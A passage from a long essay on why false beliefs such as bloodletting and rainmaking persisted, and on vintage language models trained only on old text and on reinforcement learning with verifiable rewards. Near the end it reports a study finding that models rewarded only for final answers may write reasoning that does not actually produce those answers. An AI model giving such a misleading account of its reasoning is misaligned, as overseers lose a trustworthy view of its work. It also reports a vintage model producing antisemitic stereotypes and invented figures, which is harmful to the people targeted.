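Their estimates may be close to correct. If three out of four illnesses clear up by themselves, patients will recover after three out of four sacrifices. The mistake is crediting the sacrifice without checking how many patients recover when nobody makes one.

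The Yi check their diviners by comparing one rite with another. One diviner stirs an egg yolk into water and reads from the bubbles which animal the client should sacrifice. If the client is doubtful, a second diviner burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to judge the first one's advice. If the sign is bad, the client repeats the whole procedure until a good one appears. Suppose that half of all shoulder blades crack favourably by chance. The client then gets confirmation after two readings on average, and is bound to get it eventually if he keeps going. The agreement between the two rites doesn't depend on what happens to the patient.

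Hong and Henrich built a simulation to find out when a population would overrate a technique like this. Each person keeps a tally of successes, α, and failures, β, and estimates that the technique works α / (α + β) of the time. She uses it when

estimated chance of success × benefit > cost

If a cure is worth ten times what a rite costs, it makes sense for someone to try the rite if she thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of working. Her neighbours, however, see only that she paid for it, and may conclude that she firmly believes it works. Prior beliefs matter too. In one set of simulation runs, the technique succeeded 10 per cent of the time. People who began with one imaginary success in their tally estimated its success rate at 11 per cent on average, while those who began with 20 estimated it at 34 per cent. Experience never removed this bias, because each new generation started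 with it again.

The simulated people in Hong and Henrich's model never compare the technique with chance. Hong and Henrich think this is realistic, but their model only describes how the error persists among people who don't make the comparison and doesn't show that nobody makes it.

### The arithmetic of selective reporting

People also hear about more successes than failures. Hong and Henrich suggest this happens because people tend to remember what fits their beliefs, diviners advertise their successes, and admitting that a rite failed can look disrespectful. They think Chinese historical texts probably leave out many failed predictions and failed attempts to bring rain. In *Divination* (2025), Hong also lists the preference for reporting successes as one of the social causes of belief.

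Suppose that rain follows a rite half the time, and that a town's clerks record 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures. For every 100 rites:

| | Happened | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Rain followed | 50 | 45 |
| No rain followed | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |
| Share followed by rain | 50% | 75% |

Nobody has lied, and every entry is true. The distortion is easiest to see in odds:

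odds of success in the record = true odds × (share of successes recorded / share of failures recorded)

Here the true odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the recorded odds are 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The number of rites does not appear in the formula, so a thousand years of records are as misleading as ten. A careful reader who sees that the 75 per cent rests on thousands of cases will only be more confident in the wrong figure. She could correct it by dividing the recorded odds by three, but only if she knew how many failures the clerks had left out.

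Each retelling can repeat the selection. If a historian selects from the town's records with the same preferences as the clerks, the odds of success in his book are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If an encyclopedist then does the same with the historian's book, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. This differs from careless copying because people can copy every surviving report perfectly and the rite can still appear to hardly ever fail.

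A complete record wouldn't be enough either. A reader who learned that rain followed half of all rites would also need to know how often it rained without one, and clerks have little reason to record that no rite took place. The timing of rites makes the comparison harder. *Praying for Rain* uses more than 200 years of records from Murcia in Spain, where the town could ask the Catholic church to pray for rain and the church decided when and how. If rain fell in 20 per cent of all weeks but in 50 per cent of weeks late in a dry spell, a church that waited until then to pray would see rain after half its prayers, two and a half times the ordinary rate, even if the prayers had no effect. A fair comparison would use equally late weeks in which nobody prayed.

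Written records don't by themselves expose a false belief. Hong, Slingerland and Henrich (2024) argue in *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking* that people in early China performed rites to bring rain, and note that such rites have sometimes lasted for millennia in societies that kept records. To find out whether the rites worked, people would have had to record each one before they knew whether rain followed, as the economists in Vivalt's study registered their experiments. They would have had to do the same for droughts in which they performed no rite.

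### Why daily experience corrected so little

Doctors who bled patients, anatomy professors, naval surgeons and rainmakers all held false beliefs despite plenty of contact with the world. This is a problem for critics who think a language model's main defect is its lack of such contact. A reinforcement learning researcher like Sutton can correctly reply that learning from experience requires trying different actions. A doctor who bleeds every patient can't learn from the results what would have happened otherwise. But this reply means that critics have to ask for varied experience and a way of comparing the results, rather than experience alone.

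*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how easily people stop varying what they do. In its experiment, 480 participants, arranged in chains of four generations, fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients that cost 2, 6 and 10 units. Each participant had six attempts, saw a somewhat noisy score after each one, and left advice for the next generation. Participants in later generations saw the final scores of three predecessors and chose one of them to learn from. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient.

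When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points a generation. When the plants were coloured, participants tended to match the nutrient to the flower, giving red to red flowers and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones. This cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores did not rise significantly. In both versions, participants usually chose the highest-scoring predecessor, but only 52 per cent of the solutions they tried with coloured flowers were distinct, compared with 78 per cent when the plants were grey. Choosing the best available example doesn't help much if nearly all the examples share a mistake. Participants might have overcome the mistake in a chain longer than four generations, but they also had much clearer feedback than doctors who bled their patients.

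The same history also shows a limit of learning from text alone. A reader in 1700 who knew every medical book in Europe, or a language model trained on those books, would have found overwhelming agreement that bleeding worked. The books could not have supplied the death rate among similar patients who were not bled, because doctors had not collected it, so someone had to count those deaths.

But people also learned the habit of counting from others. The James Lind Library's *The introduction of numerical methods to assess the effects of medical interventions* describes doctors who published tables of results from the 1720s, beginning with inoculation against smallpox. Some of them had clearly thought about why numbers mattered. By late in the century, others may have used numbers only because it had become customary, much as a Yasawan woman may avoid moray eel without knowing why. Louis's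 students translated his work and founded a society for medical observation. The American edition of his book, *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases*, included an appendix in which James Jackson of Boston compared Louis's results with others. The reviewer of *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* complained that medicine had suffered because doctors worked in isolation and whatever skill they acquired died with them.

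### Why correction became systematic

Individuals had made careful comparisons long before the nineteenth century, and their results were often forgotten. Historians disagree about why correction became routine.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives much of the credit to closer exchange between theory and craft. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes propositional knowledge, which is about how the world works, from prescriptive knowledge, which is about how to do things. He argues that for most of history, improvements in one did little for the other and soon stalled. During the eighteenth century, lectures, societies and encyclopedias connected the two, and progress in each came to make work in the other more productive. The history of scurvy fits his account well. The navy knew that lemons prevented the disease but not why, so nobody could say which property of a lemon a substitute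 needed to have.

Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested the idea on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. A language model trained on historical text compared each title with earlier and later ones, to estimate how innovative it was and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. Koschnick then estimated

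β = percentage change in innovativeness for each 1 per cent more drawn from the other kind of knowledge

Mokyr's feedback loop requires a positive relationship (β) in both directions. Koschnick found that the relationship was neutral or negative in the early seventeenth century and turned positive around 1740. Borrowing from unrelated subjects such as poetry and drama showed no such pattern.

That supports Mokyr's dates more strongly than it supports his account as an explanation of how errors end. A title can be new and influential but wrong, as Broussais's work was. The cases also fit the timing badly. Vesalius corrected Galen two centuries before the relationship turned positive, and the navy lost its cure for scurvy more than a century after it did. Koschnick also acknowledges that some historians think science was too undeveloped at the time to have contributed directly to industry,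 and that others put more weight on the prices of labour and energy.

In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens proposes that modern science began when its practitioners agreed to settle disputes only by empirical evidence. Scientists can draw on religion, philosophy or a sense of beauty in private, but they have to leave these out of their official arguments. Strevens considers the rule unreasonable in a way, since it excludes considerations that might be relevant. It works because people who can't win by any other means will spend years on tedious measurement. Under such a rule, Lind would have centred his book on his trial of twelve sailors and given little space to his theory of perspiration.

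Strevens's rule doesn't specify what counts as good evidence. Patin could point to patients who recovered, and a Yi client who asks for a second reading is also asking for evidence. Louis differed from Broussais mainly in knowing that a recovery means little until someone has counted the recoveries in a comparable group, and less in his respect for evidence. Strevens can answer that a community which argues only about evidence will eventually discover such standards. This may be true, but then the standards explain much of what he credits to the rule.

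Hong and Henrich put more emphasis on how knowledge is distributed. In their account, specialists in modern societies replace anecdotes with controlled trials and systematic reviews, and the public learns to discount anecdotes and trust the specialists. Most people who reject divination have therefore never tested it, just like those who accept it. Their beliefs are better because they trust people who use better methods. But this arrangement depends on how reliable the specialists are, and some, like Broussais, have been wrong.

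## Language models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to train vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. These models are close to the imaginary reader who knew every medical book of 1700 and had never seen a patient, because they learn from a period's testimony without any later checks on it. An ordinary model is trained on both the old mistakes and their corrections, so if it explains why bleeding doesn't cure pneumonia, it may only be repeating what doctors wrote after someone had counted the deaths among patients. A model trained on text up to 1820 would have to infer this from what doctors had written by then.

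### How developers build a vintage model

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three much smaller Polish models, trained on about 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918 at a total cost of roughly $104. Four-fifths of that text came from one library in Kraków, so the gaps in its collection carried over to the models.

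All this text was originally on paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into characters makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on machine transcriptions with models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. For the same amount of computing, the machine transcriptions gave only 30 per cent of the performance that the human ones did, and simple clean-up rules raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software contains a language model and is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into text that is meant to contain none. Kocur tried to correct twenty Polish passages by hand. In the eleven he could correct, about 0.7 per cent of the characters were wrong. He could not correct the other nine, often because the software had mixed the lines of two newspaper columns.

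Wrong dates are a more serious problem, since even a few modern pages can expose the model to information from after its intended cutoff. A library may catalogue every volume of a journal under the year the journal began. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues identified the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789, as the probable source. Old books can also contain modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps.

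Filters that search for modern words and dates catch some of this later text but also raise false alarms. Kocur found "Stalin" as a surname in the 1914 press, a 1908 loan that ran until 1968, and an encyclopedia's "1289" misread as "1989". He excluded 3,733 documents, including all 331 that contained the word "Hitler". He estimates that later translations and other late works still make up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the text.

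A base model only continues text, so developers who want a conversation partner have to train it further, usually with the help of modern models. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to give answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this makes talkie less true to its period, and an earlier version wrote in lists, like a web article, after such training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if its words came from an old source passage or a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But they still used modern models to help choose the answers and to write some of the questions.

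Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger model in summer 2026 and estimated that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) described talkie as "currently one of the largest" models of this kind.

### Comparing talkie with a modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computing as talkie. The modern model did better on average. Talkie came close to it on understanding language and handling numbers but was behind on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and differences in subject matter explain the rest.

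The order reverses on material from talkie's own period. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. They checked whether each model gave a genuine answer from the period a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones:

| Type of question | talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing words or sentences | 39.5% | 18.2% |
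| Passages for a stated author or setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

When talkie's conversational version had to write its own answers, it scored 22.6 per cent on knowledge and inference, while GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model trained on modern text, scored 96.1 per cent. Talkie's low score seems to be partly due to difficulty following complicated instructions, so its written answers are a poor measure of what it learned from its corpus.

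### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues tested how talkie handles the future by measuring its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise here is the pretraining loss, measured in bits and averaged over the description's bytes (about one per character in English) instead of its tokens. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with a different set of events. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it, while the curve for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed nearly flat.

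The curve is good evidence that talkie's training data contained little about later decades, but weaker evidence about which events the model would have rated unlikely. A description can be surprising because of its vocabulary rather than the event it describes. The Polish for "Second World War" was easy for Kocur's largest model to predict, at 0.73 bits per byte, because each word was ordinary in 1900. NKWD, the Polish initials of the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17 bits per byte.

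### Writing programs without having seen a computer

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s. They showed each model a few short programs as examples, gave it a hundred attempts at each new problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

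The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. Given the encoding program, talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the example with small random changes would also make that change occasionally, and could well do so in a hundred attempts. The test also ran every attempt to find the ones that worked, so talkie didn't have to identify the correct answer itself.

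### How much of the future leaked in

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that talkie contains some information from after 1930. A smaller, earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The released model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured such leaks in several models. They collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini, could describe and date correctly. The vintage models then had to explain each event and give its year. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

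| Model and cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are weak evidence that little later text leaked into the training data, because the models also fail to recall most earlier events. TypewriterLM gave a correct detail for only a fifth of earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its corpus contains text about roughly 3 per cent of the later ones. The share would be lower if some of its correct details were lucky guesses, but it could be higher because an event mentioned in one footnote is harder to recall than one discussed on thousands of pages. A larger model trained on the same text would probably recall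 more of the leaked events.

### Repeating the beliefs of a period

Kocur's models reproduce the prejudices of the Polish press. When he gave them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger ones continued it as a newspaper column. The middle-sized model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The largest imitated a demographic report and invented its statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

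That prompt named the subject, so the output shows only that the model can produce such text. Kocur also collected 2,577 continuations of prompts that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12 per cent of the continuations mentioned one. He read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If the 32 are typical, about 1 per cent of all the continuations were prejudiced, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower. He didn't rely on modern language models to judge the rest, because five he tried gave rates that differed by a factor of six.

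A model can predict what a bigoted columnist would write without treating it as true, and there is still little evidence about what vintage models treat as true. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report a systematic test of whether their models state the mistaken medicine or physics of their period as fact. The closest test is Underwood and colleagues' set of knowledge questions, where the correct answer is the one given in a reference book of the time. On these questions, talkie favoured the correct answer more often than its twin did.

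Kocur's largest model also seldom gave any sign that a prompt was about something outside its training data. When he gave it the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it filled in the year as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the union as a dynastic one. The Polish model turned unfamiliar events into familiar ones, unlike Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe in frost.

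A vintage model is also doubtful evidence of what ordinary people believed, since its training text was mostly written by people who could get published. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model does not establish what the population of its time thought, but their experiment suggests that people may treat it as evidence anyway. They had 240 people converse with either talkie or a modern model and then predict that model's moral judgements. Those who conversed with talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral than they are now.

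### Modern models in historical costume

Asking a modern model to play a historical figure takes less compute than training a new one on old text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model playing such a role also comes to represent the figure's false beliefs as true. The study used ten historical figures, including Aristotle and Darwin, and five invented characters typical of an era. One false belief used for Darwin was that light is transmitted by the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled all space.

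They measured this with a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using numbers the model computes internally. On the probe's scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also presented a claim as the model's own, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often the model defended it.

When Llama 3.3 was only instructed to play a character, it always identified itself as that character, but its internal representation of the character's false beliefs barely changed. Training on 300 answers in character raised the average score of those beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14 per cent of the time. More extensive training, first on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the model's own reflections in that role, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended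 the beliefs 62 per cent of the time. So a modern model playing Darwin mostly contradicts what it represents as true, though enough training begins to change the representation too.

The probe is imperfect. After the lighter training, the period's false beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements. One explanation, which Sturgeon and colleagues raise, is that the probe partly measures how often claims appear in text. Claims about the aether appear in many old books, but hardly anyone has written that the moon is made of iron.

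Sturgeon and colleagues did not test a vintage model, which has no later knowledge to suppress. Applying a probe to talkie would be a useful next step. If the probe gave similar scores to true statements and to false ones that people of talkie's period believed, that would be much better evidence that talkie had absorbed those beliefs than any newspaper column it could be prompted to write.

### Asking an old library for new physics

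Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The science writer Philip Ball discussed the proposal in *Nature* in 2026. Part of the evidence for the theory was already in print by 1911. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain, so anyone with a new theory of gravity could check it against a published number, as Einstein did in November 1915. Other predictions needed new observations. In 1911 Einstein had published an estimate of how far the sun bends starlight that was half the value his finished theory gave, and astronomers did not measure the bending until an eclipse in 1919.

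Michael Hla has already attempted something similar with a smaller model, GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights. For his project *Machina Mirabilis*, he trained it mainly on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that helped lead to quantum theory and relativity. His model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version whose prompts present evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, or the spectrum of light that a hot object gives off. The model then has to explain why the physics in its training text fails to account for that evidence. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, but the score means little unless we know how much of the model's answers came from sources other than the old text.

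One possible source is text from after 1900. Another of Hla's cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard GPT-1900 base model "includes some post-1900 data". According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model underlying his physics reasoning models was also trained on physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that hot objects emit energy in separate units, or quanta, and the card for a sibling model, *GPT-1905*, lists "Planck's early work" as part of that model's knowledge. A model trained on those texts could produce the idea of quanta from memory. Hla has since trained a separate version only on filtered text from before 1900, as a fair test requires.

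Hla used reinforcement learning, so the scoring can also supply information. If the rewards reflect modern physics, training can steer the model towards quanta even though no document in its corpus mentions them. Choosing among finished answers has the same effect on a smaller scale. A physicist who reads a thousand attempts and keeps the best one can add up to about 10 bits (log₂ 1000) of information that the corpus didn't contain.

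The prompts may reveal more later knowledge to the model than anything else in the test. A model asked to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails has been told that it fails, which physicists in 1900 didn't know. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, the theory was right and the cause was an undiscovered planet, Neptune. Astronomers reasonably looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed, but this time the theory was wrong. A fair test would mix anomalies that overturned a theory with anomalies that didn't, and ask the model which were which. It would also score the model's first answer instead of the best of many.

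No vintage model has passed a test like that, but the failure of a small model would prove little. Talkie can't write a program of more than a few lines, and TypewriterLM retains little of the history in its training text, so neither is likely to find a flaw in Newton's theory even if its training text contains everything needed to do so. If a larger model succeeded without leaks or hints, it would show that some of a period's errors can be corrected using only writings from that period. It would probably succeed first with errors like the one about Mercury, where someone had already published the decisive measurement. Bloodletting would be much harder, because the medical books of 1700 didn't give the death rate among patients who were not bled.

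## Whether the learner must do the checking

Once Dietl had published the death rate among pneumonia patients who had not been bled, other doctors could learn it by reading, without repeating the comparison on their own wards. Yet critics often object that a language model can't know about the world because it has no body and never tests anything. The objection could mean that a learner needs its own experience to understand what it hears, that somebody must have checked what it hears, or that it must be able to change when it turns out to be wrong. Each requirement is easier to judge if we also apply it to a person. Suppose a shepherd in Mongolia, who has never seen the sea, has read that the Pacific is about eleven kilometres deep at its deepest point.

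### Understanding through experience

It is too strict to say that understanding requires experience of the thing itself. The shepherd has no experience of what the sentence describes, but she can work out that the water there would cover any mountain on earth, much as people blind from birth can reason about colour. A more plausible requirement is some experience to build on. She has waded in rivers and walked eleven kilometres, so she has some idea of what deep water and that distance are like. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, has done neither, so it does not meet even this weaker requirement.

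No human case can show whether the weaker requirement is correct, because nobody has learned a language without any senses. The requirement also has little to do with checking. The shepherd would understand the sentence equally well if it were false, and the students who sped up the wheel tested every change without understanding why it worked. Establishing the requirement would show that a base model doesn't understand what it repeats, but not that what it repeats is unreliable. People could still learn the depth of the Pacific from the model, just as Stella's pupils learned about evolution from her even though she didn't believe in it.

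### A check somewhere in the community

Survey crews have measured the depth of the Pacific with sound, and the shepherd can rely on their work. If they had found a depth of nine kilometres, her book would have given that figure, and she would have believed it. A rough test of whether other people's checking supports a belief is whether the learner would have believed something different if the fact had been different. A base model trained on the same books passes this test for the depth of the Pacific. A reader of medical books in 1700, or a model trained on them, would have failed it for bloodletting, because the books would have recommended bleeding whether or not it worked.

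This requirement therefore separates well-founded claims from badly founded ones, whether the learner is a person or a model. It still requires somebody to keep checking anything that changes, such as the depth of a harbour that is filling with silt.

### Changing when the world disagrees

Suppose a new survey finds a deeper point. The shepherd will learn of it only through another report, and if she believes that report, she will give the new figure from then on. So she can be corrected without checking anything herself, but only if other people's checks can reach her and change her mind. Lackey's Quinn, who would believe his friend whatever the evidence, fails this requirement.

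A base model fails it too, at least on its own, because its weights stopped changing when pretraining ended. If a user pastes in a report of the new survey, the model may use the new figure for the rest of that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the old figure. Patel pointed out to Sutton that a model working on a maths problem can notice that its approach is wrong and start again, but that change doesn't outlast the conversation either.

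Developers can fix this by connecting the model to a search engine or by training it again on newer text. The objection then becomes that the model can't go on learning unless somebody arranges it, which is a different objection from its having learned from text.

### Whether prior knowledge needs ground truth

Sutton doubts that later training can fix a model that was first trained on text. He told Patel that there can't be prior knowledge unless something determines what is true. In his view, pretraining gives a model no goal, and without a goal there is no right thing for it to say. In reinforcement learning, he said, the reward determines what is right, so people can supply prior knowledge and the system can check it.

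Allowing this weakens his argument. A developer can take a pretrained model and reward it for solving maths problems. When this training begins, the model's weights are unchanged, but its answers can now be right or wrong, so what it learned from text can serve as an initial belief about which answers are right. A system can therefore acquire a belief without ground truth, as long as ground truth is available when it tests the belief.

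Patel made a similar argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He thought the important question was whether a model of what people say can help a system learn from ground truth, and that it obviously can. Reinforcement learning had produced models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no one could have trained them to do so from random weights. He compared Sutton's objection to telling someone who is pasteurising milk not to boil it because people will drink it cold.

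The starting point matters because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose that a solution is 20 tokens long, that only one sequence of tokens is correct, and that the model chooses from 50,000 tokens at each step. A model that guesses at random succeeds about once in 10^94 attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward. If pretraining has raised the probability of each correct token to 0.8, the model succeeds with probability 0.8^20, or about once in 87 attempts. Real problems have many acceptable solutions, but most solutions are far longer than 20 tokens.

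Even a model that sometimes succeeds learns little from each attempt. If its chance of success is p, the result of one attempt provides on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward at the end of an attempt gives, on average, one bit of information when the probability of success, p, is a half and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens. Patel raises this problem himself, noting that animals learn from everything they observe and not only from a reward at the end. He also concedes to Sutton that current models need enormous amounts of data, depend on a limited supply of human text, and don't learn continually.

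### What human games gave AlphaGo

Sutton's other objection is practical. He agreed that researchers can always start from human knowledge and add learning from experience later, but said this has always turned out badly because they become attached to the human approach. Both men cited the board game Go.

Silver and colleagues (2016) at Google DeepMind trained part of their program AlphaGo to predict experts' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it by having it play against itself. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and at first played at random. It explored possible continuations from each position, then trained its network to predict which moves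 this search favoured and who won. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that one motive was that human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours and ran on 4 specialised chips instead of 48, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). It then won a match between them by 100 games to none. But the two programs also differed in design, so DeepMind trained another network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this network played better than AlphaGo Zero for about the first 20 hours of training, then fell behind. It levelled off at a rating of about 3500, roughly 500 points below AlphaGo Zero. In the Elo rating system,

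expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

so a 500-point lead means winning about 95 per cent of games. The weaker network was nevertheless better at predicting what human experts would play. This supports the critics' point that learning to predict people is different from learning to succeed at what they are doing.

That network only imitated people, however, whereas Patel wants imitation followed by learning from results. The closest test of his proposal is AlphaGo Master, which had nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-chosen features. As Patel would expect, starting from human games didn't prevent it from becoming much stronger than any human player. But AlphaGo Zero, which started without human games, won 89 of the 100 games between the two programs, as Sutton would expect.

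AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that players had developed over generations, and found strategies outside the tradition. The tradition was therefore sound in many places, perhaps because players who followed bad advice lost games.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus objected that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, since its developers had given it the rules and a design suited to the game. The rules are especially important because a computer can use them to play out a game and determine the winner without observing the world. Nobody can write rules that would let a computer work out in the same way whether a patient will survive.

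Go is also unusually easy to start learning from scratch, because even two players who move at random produce a winner. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn something from its first game. But random text almost never solves a maths problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible despite the many choices of words. They argue that it also confines the model, because attempts that stray far from familiar text usually fail.

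### How developers check a model after pretraining

Developers have long used people's preferences to train models after pretraining. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with verifiable rewards, which a program can assign by testing the result. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt receives a score:

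score = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the correct ones score 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

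The known answer usually comes from whoever wrote the problem, so this check still relies on testimony. If the answer key is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer. When a model writes software, developers can run the program and see what it does, although someone has to choose the tests and a faulty program may pass them. A formal proof checker goes further by verifying that every step follows from the axioms, but it can still accept a proof of the wrong statement if someone mistranslated the problem into formal language.

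*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more while a proof checker tested its work.

Checking the answer doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for its final answer does not ensure that its written reasoning clearly supports the answer or influences it. Likewise, a pupil marked only on her answers may write out working that she didn't use to reach them.

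### New ability or better selection

Yue and colleagues questioned whether this training teaches models anything new. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They trained a model with seven billion weights on maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

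| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. In a separate test on 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did increase the number of problems it could solve, so in these experiments a model gained more new ability from another model's text than from checking its own answers.

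One reply is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a success only if the reasoning was also valid, and found that training helped for every number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't explain all of the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues took an easier set of problems, read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

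Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame continued training on problems that the model can already sometimes solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can hardly raise its success within 256 attempts. The practice can still make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Over most of a long training run in their experiment, single-attempt success rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had never solved, but failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times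 out of eight, its success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

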